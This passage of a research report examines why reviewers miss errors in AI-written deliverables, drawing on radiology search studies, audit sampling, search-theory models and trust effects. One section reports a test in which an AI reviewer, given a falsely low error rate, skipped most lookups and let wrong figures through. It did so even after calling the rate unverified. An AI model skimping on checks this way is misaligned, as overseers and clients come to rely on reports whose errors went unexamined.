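Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment with a known number of faults in AI-written code. Recent work describes the code itself more than how well reviewers find its faults. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared large samples of both kinds. The AI models produced about 4,000 fewer defective samples than human developers in Python, but about 22,000 more in Java. AI code also had more high-risk security weaknesses, such as passwords written directly into the program. It tended to be concise and uniform, so, like the tidy workbooks in MBABench-2.0, it may look fine to a reviewer even when something is wrong.

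*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes one case in which such a fault was missed at first. An AI model wrote 163 lines of code that passed the automated checks, and the developer approved them. A later, more structured review found two serious faults, including a list of permitted tools that left out five common ones. That omission is the same kind of error as the missing tenancies in GDP.xlsx, though one case can't provide a detection rate.

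*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on online articles about code review, including one about a company where AI reviews 769 AI-written pull requests a month. These articles may explain how teams are changing their reviews, but they don't measure how many faults people miss.

### How well does the comparison fit business documents?

Code reviewers have a major advantage because they can run a program and compare its output with what it should produce. Many projects also have automated tests that do this whenever the code changes. But running a program doesn't make its faults obvious. When Basili and Selby's professionals tested programs this way, their inputs exposed 62% of the faults, and they noticed only about 70% of those, even though they had the specification and the wrong output in front of them.

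A workbook is partly like a program, since a reviewer can change an input and see what happens. But in the purchase package, the total that leaves out row 17 would still change as expected when the reviewer changed any of the other seven costs. To find the error this way, the reviewer would have to change the cost in row 17 and notice that the total stayed the same. Few business workbooks come with tests that do this automatically.

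Reviewers can't run a report to test it, as they can with code. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, a comment just above the faulty code stated the correct discount rule, and about half of the participants still missed the fault. The evidence against the invented market figure and the tax deduction is outside the purchase package, so reviewers will probably find errors like these less often unless they make a point of checking outside sources.

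However, code is harder to read than prose, and a contradiction between two slides may be much easier to spot than a missing "break". Fregnan and colleagues also made sure that the two faulty files were unrelated, so their experiment provides little evidence about contradictions between files.

The effect of position seems more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to code. A reviewer who starts with the workbook and reaches the deck near the end of an hour may well check the deck less carefully. In a pairwise comparison, graders might likewise find fewer errors in whichever deliverable they open second. If they usually opened the AI deliverable second, its win rate would be too high. Randomising the order would remove this bias on average, but graders would still miss errors in both deliverables.

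## Why are second errors, unexpected errors and rare errors missed?

A file's position affects what reviewers find in it. What they have already found, what they are looking for and how often they expect to find anything wrong may matter too. Psychologists have studied these influences mainly with images, such as X-rays and screens full of letters, and they distinguish three effects:

| Effect | What happens | How researchers test for it |
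|---|---|---|
| Subsequent search miss | Someone finds one target and then misses another in the same image | Remove the target people found and see whether they now find the other |
| Inattentional blindness | Someone busy with one task fails to notice something unexpected in plain view | Put in something that has nothing to do with the task, then find out who noticed it |
| Prevalence effect | People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare | Change how many images contain a target and keep the targets the same |

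All three can contribute to one missed error, and an ordinary review gives no way to tell them apart.

### Do people stop after finding one target?

Radiologists noticed in the 1960s that someone who found one abnormality in an X-ray often overlooked another. They suspected that the first finding satisfied the searcher, who then stopped looking, so they called the effect "satisfaction of search". *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research, reports that nobody tested this explanation for about 30 years. It also cites an estimate that such misses cause up to a third of certain reading errors in radiology.

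In 1991, Kevin Berbaum's team tested whether radiologists miss abnormalities because they stop searching after finding one. The team showed them chest X-rays with a real abnormality and added an artificial nodule, a small round spot, to half of the images. The radiologists missed the real abnormality more often when the nodule was there, but they spent about as long on those images as on the others, so they didn't seem to be stopping early. In 1998, the team tracked radiologists' eyes and found that they looked at the real abnormality for just as long whether or not there was a nodule.

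These results led psychologists to look for other causes. One possible cause is that people start looking for more of what they have just found. In simulated baggage searches with nearly 100 possible targets, people missed the second item less often when it was similar to the first, such as when both were pistols. They still missed some second items that were identical to the first, so this can't be the whole explanation.

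A found target may also keep using memory and attention. In an experiment by Cain and Mitroff, people found more second targets when the first one disappeared from the screen once they had found it. Many researchers now prefer the neutral name "subsequent search misses" because of the doubts about early stopping.

The best evidence for early stopping comes from *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Each of the 36 main photographs had three versions, with an easy face, a hard face or both. Participants saw only one version of each photograph and knew it might contain zero, one or two faces. They had an average of 30 seconds per photograph. Sixty members of the public took part, followed by 18 radiologists at a conference, who saw half as many photographs.

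| | Public | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found the hard face when it was alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Found the hard face when the easy one was there too | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Average time when they missed a hard face that was alone | 16.5 seconds | 31.9 seconds |
| Average time when they found the easy face and missed the hard one | 12.8 seconds | 21.2 seconds |

The hard face was identical in both conditions, but both groups found it less often and gave up sooner when an easy face was also present. The radiologists' times, unlike the public's, include the time spent reporting a face, so the radiologists actually stopped searching even earlier than the table shows.

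After finding the easy face, members of the public kept searching for an average of about nine seconds before giving up on the hard one. People who usually searched longer found more of the hard faces, and their success rate fell less when an easy face was also present. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if people missed hard faces because they stopped searching too early.

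Hollingworth and colleagues suggest that Berbaum's team missed the effect in 1991 because they measured the total time spent on each image. That total includes the time a radiologist spends examining and reporting the nodule, which can hide a shorter search afterwards. A later study by the same team supports this explanation. When chest scans contained an added nodule, readers spent nine seconds longer on the part with the nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest of the scan.

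Stopping early therefore probably causes some misses, at least when people are short of time, but it can't explain all of them. In a 1995 X-ray study, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. More time would have helped with those only if the radiologists had used it to reconsider what they had already seen.

### Does the usual calculation exaggerate the effect?

Some of the published evidence for subsequent search misses comes from a flawed calculation. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) shows that this calculation can produce an effect where none exists.

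Suppose people find an easy target 90% of the time and a hard one 65% of the time, and finding one makes no difference to the other. When they find both, they find the easy one first in 80% of cases. In 1,000 images with both targets, the results would be:

| What people find | Images |
|---|---|
| Both, the easy target first | 468 |
| Both, the hard target first | 117 |
| Only the easy target | 315 |
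| Only the hard target | 65 |
| Neither | 35 |

People find the hard target in 650 of the 1,000 images, or 65%, exactly as often as when it is alone. But the usual calculation is meant to measure what happens after people find the easy target, so it includes only the 783 images where they find that one first. They find the hard target in 468 of those, or about 60%. The rate appears to fall by five percentage points because the calculation leaves out the 117 images where the hard target is easy enough to find first and the 65 where people find only the hard target.

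To correct for this, Becker and colleagues calculate the rate that the usual method would give if there were no effect. If *p* is the detection rate for the hard target alone and *f* is the share of double finds in which the easy target came first, the expected rate is *pf* / (*pf* + 1 − *p*). In this case it is 0.52/0.87, or about 60%. Only a lower rate is evidence that finding one target makes people miss the other.

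In two letter-search experiments with 59 students in total, the effect was statistically significant under the usual calculation but not under the corrected one. In another team's data, the correction shrank the effect from 1.63 standard deviations to 0.95, which was still significant. The bias also affects some radiology studies, though others counted every detection and still found a loss.

The forest experiment passes this test. The rates in its table include every photograph, whichever face people found first. Hollingworth and colleagues also analysed separately the cases where people found the easy face first. In those cases, the public found the hard face 46.2% of the time, compared with a corrected expectation of 55.4%. For radiologists, the figures were 47.4% and 66.3%. So a loss of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points is a fair estimate for this task, although 18 radiologists are too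 few to give a precise figure for that group.

*Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger but less certain effect. In the study, 34 people with breast-imaging experience and 42 students searched for simulated lesions. They found 52.2% of lesions that were alone but only 29.6% of second lesions. The true loss is probably smaller than this 22.6-point difference, because the team tried to remove the bias by comparing matched images, a method that, according to Becker and colleagues, leaves most of it in place.

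The same experiment tested whether people look for more of what they have just found. Students found 36.7% of second lesions when they were the same type as the first and 18.9% when they were different. Experienced readers found about the same share of each, 29.4% of matching lesions and 29.8% of different ones. They found matching lesions faster, so the first lesion may have influenced where they looked, but it didn't make them miss more of the other type.

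### Why do people miss things in plain view?

People can miss a large, obvious object even when they haven't already found something else. In one experiment, people watched a video of a ball game and counted the passes between players in white shirts. About half did not notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene.

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to find lung nodules in five CT scans. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and contained about ten nodules on average. In the last scan, the researchers put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, across five of the images. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that 20 of the 24 did not mention the gorilla, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it.

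The radiologists were looking for small, round, white nodules, and the gorilla was big, irregular and black. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) suggests that looking for one kind of thing directs attention away from others. Wolfe regards them as competent radiologists with ordinary human limits.

A gorilla has no medical importance, so a radiologist might reasonably ignore it. The same group later tested findings that do matter to patients and concluded that experience alone still did not protect against missing them. Experience did seem to help in a simulated traffic stop, where 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the car's dashboard.

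Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 papers and found that many did not clearly show inattentional blindness. In a proper test, the object is entirely unexpected, people can do their task without noticing it, and the researchers ask them directly whether they saw it. One team put a gorilla in three X-rays, but anyone who spotted it in the first would have been ready for it in the other two. By this standard, a reviewer who knows that AI reports often contain invented sources but misses one has not shown inattentional blindness.

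What people are looking for can also affect what they miss when the strict definition doesn't apply. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain and spine specialists who read MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions. Specialists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two specialists instructed to look for that type of lesion found none in an average of 4.5 patients.

### Do readers miss unexpected sentences?

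In an experiment that used written reports instead of images, Kates, Perche and colleagues (*Don't blink*, 2021) gave 90 physicians four radiology reports and 12 minutes to read them. The physicians had to describe any abnormalities, rate how serious they were and suggest what to do next. The researchers had inserted an out-of-place sentence in the body of one report.

For 46 physicians, the added sentence was "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light," a normal eye examination result that makes no sense in a description of bones on a scan. Ten of them (21.7%) noted it. The other 44 physicians got a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead," and 33 of them (75%) noted it.

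The true detection rates may be higher, because nobody asked the physicians directly whether they had noticed anything odd. Some may have seen the sentence about pupils and thought it wasn't worth mentioning. In a real review, though, an error that a reader notices but doesn't report still goes uncorrected. Before the experiment, colleagues who knew to look for the added text found it easily.

The gap between the detection rates for the two sentences is more relevant to AI-written work than either rate. Physicians usually noticed text that sounded wrong for a medical report, but most did not report medical-sounding text that was in the wrong place. AI models rarely put anything as out of place as a television quotation in a valuation, but they do write plausible professional sentences that don't fit the case. A reader concentrating on the conclusions may miss these in the same way.

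### Do people miss more when targets are rare?

Airport screeners and radiologists spend most of their time looking at images with nothing to find. In North America, three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, according to Wolfe. Laboratory experiments usually put a target in half of the images, so psychologists began to ask whether the results applied when targets were this rare.

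*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people missed about 10% of targets when targets were common and 30% to 40% or more when they were rare, even though the rare targets were no harder to see. People who seldom find a target tend to give up sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report one. They therefore miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms.

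A meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches where 40% to 60% of images contained a target and searches where 1% to 30% did, most often 2% to 5%. People became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The average may overestimate the shift, because small studies reported bigger shifts and usable data were unavailable for more than half of the eligible comparisons. The direction of the shift is well established, though, and professionals showed no reliable difference from novices.

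Telling people after each image whether they were right makes them more likely to miss rare targets. They are nearly always told that there was nothing to find, so they learn to expect nothing. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check for fake identity documents, found no support for using feedback to reduce these errors.

Without feedback, the effect can disappear. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people became more cautious about rare lesions only when they received feedback. Without it, they became slightly less cautious, though the difference could have been due to chance. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* also describes how rarity can shift people's judgement in either direction when they look for cancerous blood cells.

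Feedback can help if it teaches people to expect more targets. In one experiment, people searched long runs of images with very few targets, interrupted by short bursts in which half of the images had one. The bursts helped people find more of the rare targets afterwards if they received feedback only during the bursts, but made almost no difference if they received feedback throughout.

Instructions can change expectations too. In *Great expectations*, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) asked students to find the letter T among similar shapes. Every screen had one or two Ts. The researchers told 45 students this, but told 39 others that there could be none, one or two. Neither group got feedback after the practice round.

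| | Told there could be none | Told there was at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Found a hard T that was alone | 70.3% | 82.6% |
| Found an easy T that was alone | 91.0% | 94.5% |
| Marked a wrong item when a hard T was alone | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| Found both Ts when there were two | 56.2% | 53.1% |

A one-sentence instruction raised the detection rate for hard targets by 12 percentage points, but also led to a few more false alarms. The benefit lasted for the whole experiment, probably because the less hopeful students gave up early, found fewer targets and had no way to learn what they had missed. The instruction did not help anyone find a second target, perhaps because it gave no reason to expect one. Cox and colleagues recruited the two groups one after the other instead of assigning students at random, so existing differences between the groups could explain some of the effect.

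### What happens as a producer's errors become rarer?

If the prevalence effect applies to documents, reviewers will miss a larger share of the errors as AI systems make fewer of them. Suppose an AI system gets one total wrong in 50 of 100 workbooks, and a newer system does so in only four of 100. Assume also that reviewers miss 10% of the wrong totals when they are common and 35% when they are rare, as people do in some image searches.

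| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Workbooks with a wrong total | 50 | 4 |
| Wrong totals that reviewers find, on average | 45 | 2.6 |
| Wrong totals that escape, on average | 5 | 1.4 |

Clients are better off with the newer system because fewer errors get past review. But the detection rate would have dropped from 90% to 65%, even though the reviewers and the type of error were the same. As a result, the number of errors that reviewers find falls by a factor of about 17, while the real number falls by a factor of 12.5. Anyone who relied on the reviewers' count would overestimate the improvement.

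People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This prevalence effect may plausibly apply to graders of AI work, but the evidence is indirect. The effect is weaker without feedback, and these graders rarely learn which errors they missed. A grader's starting expectations may matter more. Someone who believes that a new model seldom makes mistakes might check less, find few errors and take this as confirmation.

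The meaning of "rare" is also unclear for a long document. An experienced reviewer could expect every large workbook to contain an error. But only a small share of its cells may be wrong, and a particular type of error, such as an invented source, may appear in few packages. None of these experiments shows which of the three rates would affect how often a reviewer misses errors.

### How far do results on images apply to documents?

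There is little evidence from documents. Kates and colleagues used written reports, but the experiments described here on second targets and rare targets all used images. Those images took seconds to search, whereas a reviewer may spend an hour on a package. The reviewer also usually has to do more than look. To find a wrong formula, for example, they have to work out what the formula should be.

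The code-review experiment by Fregnan and colleagues allows a rough check for subsequent search misses. Of the 106 participants, 52 found the boundary fault and 50 found the missing "break". If finding one fault made no difference to finding the other, about 25 people should have found both (52 × 50/106). The actual number was 26, so there is no sign that finding one fault made people miss the other. But the experiment wasn't designed to test this, and careful reviewers are more likely to find both faults, which could hide a real effect. A proper test would compare this code with a version containing only one of the faults.

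The spreadsheet experiments don't show whether people miss a larger share of errors when there are fewer of them, because the people, spreadsheets and types of error were too different for a fair comparison.

Memory should be less of a problem when reviewing documents, because a reviewer can write an error down and move on. Early stopping could matter more, because a radiologist has a duty to report every abnormality, while a grader in a pairwise comparison only has to decide which deliverable is better. One serious error may settle that, leaving the grader little reason to look for another. But graders still have to read on to judge the structure and style, so they may come across other errors.

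### The purchase package

Suppose a reviewer of the purchase package starts with the workbook and finds that the total leaves out row 17. The reviewer would naturally check the other totals next. This is sensible, since the same mistake may appear elsewhere and the check might take only ten minutes. But it finds nothing in this package, because the only other error in the workbook is the tax deduction, and its arithmetic is correct.

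After finding an error worth $2.72 million on the price, the reviewer might miss the deduction because they decide they have seen enough to reject the package. They might also keep going but look only for more bad totals. The mammogram study gives mixed support for this second explanation, since students found fewer lesions of a different type but experienced readers did not. An accountant who knows that formula errors and tax errors often occur together may likewise switch easily between them.

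The reviewer might even read "office building" in the asset list while checking that the purchase prices add up, and not connect it with the tax rule, much as the physicians read past the sentence about pupils. This would strictly be inattentional blindness only if the reviewer had no reason to expect a tax error and knew enough to recognise one.

Rarity could matter too. If the reviewer has checked 50 packages from the same system without finding a misapplied tax rule, they may stop opening the asset list.

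A researcher could test whether the bad total makes the deduction harder to find. Half of the reviewers would get the package as it is, and the other half a copy with the total corrected. If 30% of the first group and 45% of the second caught the deduction, finding the bad total would probably explain the difference. If both groups caught it equally often, it would make more sense to check whether the reviewers knew the tax rule.

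## How much can a reviewer find in about an hour?

An hour is too short to check a large package in full, so what a reviewer finds depends largely on which parts they check. The report in the purchase package has 60 sourced figures. If it takes three minutes to find a source, open it and compare the number, tracing all 60 would take three hours, and a reviewer could trace ten in half an hour. Three minutes is an assumption, since some links open in seconds and some studies are behind paywalls.

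### What are the odds of tracing an invented figure?

If the reviewer picks those ten at random, the chance of tracing a single invented figure is one in six, or about 17%.

If three of the 60 figures are invented and the reviewer leaves 50 untraced, the chance of missing the first invented figure is 50/60. If the reviewer misses it, the chance of missing the second is 49/59, and after two misses, the chance of missing the third is 48/58. Multiplying these gives a 57% chance of missing all three, so the chance of tracing at least one is 43%.

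| Figures traced | Time | Chance of tracing a single invented figure | Chance of tracing at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 17% | 43% |
| 20 | 1 hour | 33% | 71% |
| 30 | 1.5 hours | 50% | 88% |
| 40 | 2 hours | 67% | 97% |
| 60 | 3 hours | 100% | 100% |

The last column makes tracing look more effective than it is, because a reviewer who traces ten figures and finds an invented one has usually found only one of the three. On average, the ten figures traced include a sixth of the invented ones, however many there are.

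Auditors can't check everything either. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing US public companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, tells auditors to examine any item that could by itself make the accounts materially wrong, and to sample from the rest. A reviewer who followed this advice would always check the $7.8 million deduction in the workbook. The rule gives no reason to single out the $4.2 billion market figure, because it isn't part of the accounts.

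Sampling the items on a list also can't reveal what the list leaves out. The PCAOB suggests looking for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents instead of the sales records. Similarly, a reviewer could have found the tenancies missing from the AI's reply by picking tenancies from GDP.xlsx and looking for them in the reply.

Workbooks take longer to check than citations. Powell and colleagues audited 50 workbooks and took a median of 25 minutes per worksheet, so an hour would cover a little over two of the five worksheets in the median workbook. They thought an effective audit would take five to ten hours, or less if the auditor knew the subject or could question the developer.

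### What does a clean sample prove?

Suppose the reviewer traces ten randomly chosen figures and all of them are genuine. By the statistical "rule of three", if *n* randomly chosen items are all correct, the error rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For ten figures, that limit is about 30%.

If a share *p* of a very large set is wrong, the chance that *n* random items are all correct is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance is 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. When *n* is large, that is close to 3/*n*, which gives the rule. For ten items, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%.

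Because the report has only 60 figures, the reviewer can get a slightly tighter limit by counting the possible samples. If 15 figures were invented, the chance that a random sample of ten would include none of them is 4.2%. With 14 invented figures, the chance is 5.4%. If all ten sampled figures are genuine, the reviewer can rule out 15 or more invented figures at 95% confidence, but not 14.

Auditors often use samples that are not much larger. Caster, Massey and Wright (2000), in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, cite evidence of samples of 25 to 30 items. Even a sample of 30 with no errors is consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%. Auditors usually have other evidence, such as tests of the client's controls and comparisons with earlier years.

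A statistical confidence level can also sound more reassuring than it should. *Sampling risk vs. nonsampling risk in the auditor's logic process* (Felix, 1978) describes an audit of a utility company with about 526,000 customer accounts. The auditors asked a sample of customers to confirm what they owed, calculated a range for the total, and wrote that they were "95% confident that the accounts receivable balance is fairly stated".

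The 95% covered only the risk that the sample was unrepresentative, not the risk that customers had confirmed wrong balances or that staff had handled the replies badly. Auditors at several firms could explain these other risks when Felix asked. But when he showed them a confidence interval, they talked as if it covered all of these risks.

### Errors in the items a reviewer checks

The PCAOB calls the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample "sampling risk". "Nonsampling risk" covers every other reason an auditor might miss an error, including choosing an unsuitable test and failing to recognise an error in a document the auditor has examined. Checking every item removes only the sampling risk.

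The standard, in wording that applies until December 15, 2026, states that good planning and supervision can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level. The experimental evidence is less encouraging. Auditors record their tests in working papers, which a more senior colleague then reviews. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) summarises experiments in which researchers planted errors in these working papers. Reviewers rarely found more than 50% of the errors, even in highly simplified settings, and found less than 50% in somewhat more realistic ones. But reviewers who specialised in the client's industry found 75% of the errors common in that industry.

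These rates probably combine errors that reviewers read but failed to recognise with errors on pages they skimmed, so the rates don't show exactly how often an auditor reads an error and accepts it. The reviewers may also have been unaware of how much they were missing. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that both junior and senior auditors were overconfident in their judgements about errors in working papers.

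Some tests also miss particular kinds of error. Caster and colleagues cite five studies in which researchers planted equal numbers of overstatements and understatements in customer balances, then asked customers to confirm the balances. Customers reported more of the overstatements, presumably because they are quicker to object to a bill that is too high. A larger sample would not have corrected this. The auditors of California Micro Devices missed a fraud because they did not investigate why the company had written off about a third of the money its customers owed, an item large enough to see without sampling.

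Both risks apply to the purchase package. Suppose a reviewer traces ten of the 60 figures and recognises half of the invented ones among them. The reviewer has about an 8% chance of catching any given invented figure, and about a 23% chance of catching at least one of three. The one-half rate is an assumption and may be too low for this job, because failing to find the cited study is a strong warning.

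### How does the chance of finding an error grow with time?

Sampling arithmetic works best when a reviewer checks separate items of similar size. For a whole deliverable, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a formula from search theory that B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 US Navy report. If the deliverable contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

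where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The Greek letter κ (kappa) stands for the average time it would take to find the error if the reviewer kept looking until they found it. The formula assumes that each minute of checking is equally likely to reveal an error that remains unfound. With a κ of 40 minutes, that chance is about 2.5% a minute.

The reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error within 40 minutes, the average search time. The chance is more than 50% because a few very long searches raise the average. Doubling the time never doubles the chance, because the reviewer would sometimes have found the error in the original time anyway.

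| Time on one deliverable | κ = 20 minutes | κ = 40 minutes | κ = 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 53% | 31% | 17% |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 53% | 31% |
| 60 minutes | 95% | 78% | 53% |
| 120 minutes | over 99% | 95% | 78% |

With a κ of 40 minutes, a reviewer who spends an hour on one deliverable has a 78% chance of finding a given error. A grader who splits the hour evenly between two deliverables has a 53% chance of finding a given error in either one. If each deliverable contains one error, the grader has a 28% chance of finding both. Splitting GDPval's longer average of 109 minutes evenly would raise the chance of finding a given error from 53% to 74%, provided the grader spent none of that time on the request or the reference files.

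The 40 minutes is only illustrative. Lijo's examples use five minutes, which seems far too short for a package with several files. Earlier experiments give a rough idea of realistic values. Bishop and McDaid's professionals corrected 72% of the errors in a small workbook in 28 minutes, which implies a κ of about 22 minutes. The same calculation gives about 41 minutes for their students and about four hours for Basili and Selby's programmers.

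These values are crude because the participants decided when to stop and the errors differed in difficulty. They still suggest that 40 minutes could be too low for a workbook, a report and a deck together. If it is, 78% is too optimistic.

### Where does the model fail?

The model does not hold when a reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise an error. More time then helps only if the reviewer uses it to look up the missing rule. For example, most of the 12 experts who missed the mistake in the video about cell division would probably still have missed it if they had spent longer watching.

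Suppose a reviewer could recognise the bad total and the invented figure in the purchase package but not the misapplied tax rule. With a κ of 40 minutes for the first two, the reviewer would find on average 52% of the three errors in an hour, and only 67% with unlimited time.

κ also depends on the reviewer. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, found that audit seniors caught more mechanical errors, while managers, who rank above them, caught more conceptual ones. In audit research, a conceptual error is a misapplied procedure or a misread result. Carrasco (2016) found that junior auditors who had first prepared basic tests caught more planted mechanical errors than those who had only reviewed such tests.

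Errors also differ in how long they take to find, which a single κ doesn't capture. Suppose half of the errors in a deliverable have a κ of ten minutes and half have a κ of 100. A reviewer would find about 60% of all the errors in the first half hour but only another 12% in the second. If every error had a κ of 40 minutes, the reviewer would find another 25% in the second half hour. A reviewer who quickly finds several easy errors may therefore overestimate how many more they would find by continuing.

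The formula also assumes that the reviewer keeps looking with the same care and raises no false alarms. Lijo's model allows for only one important error per draft, so it can't represent how finding one error may affect the search for another.

### Why would trust in the author reduce checking?

Lijo uses the same formula to work out how long a reviewer should check. Suppose κ is five minutes, which gives the reviewer roughly a one-in-five chance per minute of finding an error if there is one. Suppose also that a known error takes ten minutes to fix and one that reaches the client takes up ten hours, so finding an error saves 590 minutes. If 10% of the author's drafts contain an error, the first minute of checking saves about 11.8 minutes on average (0.1 × 0.2 × 590).

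Each further minute of checking saves less time, because the reviewer may already have found any error that was there. After 12.3 minutes, another minute saves only a minute, so stopping then minimises the total time.

Now suppose another reviewer believes that the author gets only 1% of drafts wrong. To this reviewer, the first minute seems to save only about 1.2 minutes, and checking stops seeming worthwhile after 50 seconds. The drafts are the same, but the results are very different:

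| | Believes 10% of drafts are wrong (true) | Believes 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent checking | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Chance of finding an error that is there | 92% | 15% |
| Share of all drafts that go out with an error | 0.85% | 8.5% |

The trusting reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes per draft once the effect of the extra missed errors is included. A distrustful reviewer who thought the error rate was ten times higher than it was would lose only about seven minutes.

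Lijo proves that when a reviewer who minimises expected cost lowers their estimate of the error rate, they check for no longer than before and let through at least as many errors. This holds however the chance of finding an error grows with time, but the exact numbers depend on the exponential formula.

Apart from the prevalence effect, detection rates could also fall as AI improves because rarer errors justify less checking time. In the model, if the true error rate dropped from 10% to 2% and the reviewer knew it, the best checking time would fall to 4.3 minutes and the chance of finding an error that is present would fall to 58%. The share of drafts that go out with an error would stay at 0.85%. Better AI would therefore save the reviewer time without making the finished work more accurate, until errors became so rare that checking was no longer worthwhile.

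### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested part of this model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, using short financial briefs written by a smaller Claude model. Each brief gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all, and contained either one planted error or none. The companies had filed their accounts after the models' training data was collected, so the reviewer couldn't rely on figures from its training. It could look up the accounts one line at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief.

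Under the instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

In the main test, 30% of the briefs contained an error. The reviewer checked the same 40 briefs after being given either the true error rate or a rate of 3%, ten times too low:

| | Given the true rate of 30% | Given a false rate of 3% |
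|---|---|---|
| Reviews with no lookups | 0 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Briefs that went out with a wrong figure | 0 of 40 | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |

With the false rate, the reviewer checked an average of seven fewer of the nine figures. It missed nine of the 12 planted errors, all in briefs where it had not looked up a line that would have exposed the wrong figure. Whenever it looked up such a line, it corrected the figure. The false rate therefore reduced how much the reviewer checked without changing its judgement of what it checked.

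A third version added an instruction to treat claims about the author's record as unverified, but this barely helped. The reviewer still made seven fewer lookups than when it was given the true rate, and 17.5% of the briefs went out with an error. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

Some results did not match the formula. When the reviewer was given accurate error rates, 96% of its reviews checked either none or all of the nine figures, whereas the formula predicts a gradual increase in checking. In a separate test with a fixed number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, compared with about 28%, 62% and 95% under the best-fitting version of the formula. The formula can't reach 100% because it sets no end to the search, but nine lookups covered everything in the brief.

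This experiment used one AI model, and the instructions told it the penalties. Much of the model's behaviour came from weighing those penalties correctly but with a false number. Human graders usually aren't given an error rate or a penalty for missing an error, so the size of the effect may be very different for them.

### Do people check less when they trust the author?

In an equivalent experiment on people, researchers would give participants the same drafts, tell them different error rates and count the planted errors they missed. Several studies come close, and their evidence that trust reduces effort is clearer than their evidence that it lets more errors through.

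Audit reviewers provide the nearest comparison. Asare and McDaniel (1996), in *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity*, compared reviewers who knew the person who had prepared the working papers with reviewers who did not. Those who did not know the preparer redid more of the work, as the model would predict if they trusted it less, but they did not find more errors in individual items. They found fewer wrong overall conclusions on complex tasks, and there was no difference on routine tasks. Familiarity isn't the same as overrating the preparer, since a reviewer who knows someone may also know where that person tends to go wrong.

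In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés, some with recommendations from an AI system. According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with the weaker AI. *Human-AI collaboration*, by Collins, reports that the weaker AI was right 75% of the time. The recruiters' behavior fits the idea that trust reduces checking, but they were assessing job candidates, not looking for errors in a finished document. The AI's quality also differed between the groups, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of recruiters' beliefs about the AI.

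Lijo also discusses an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task the researchers chose because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% of their answers were correct. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took an average of 26.2 minutes, and 60% of their answers were correct. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have known it could be wrong but seen little reason to check, since a mistake in an experiment would have almost no consequences for them.

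Scientific peer review provides a weaker test, as some journals hide authors' names from reviewers and others don't. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined randomised trials of this practice and found no clear effect on the quality of reviews or on how often reviewers recommended rejection. The results were consistent with anything from 61% lower to 50% higher odds of recommending rejection, so a sizeable effect is still possible. The trials also rated each review as a whole instead of counting the errors reviewers found.

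## How do missed errors change an AI win rate?

Missed errors raise an AI system's win rate when they are mainly in the AI's work, and lower it when they are mainly in the human's. A small mathematical model shows how large the effect can be and when it changes direction. Its error rates are illustrative, but the 50% detection rate used in most examples is close to what reviewers achieved on small spreadsheets.

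### A model of one comparison

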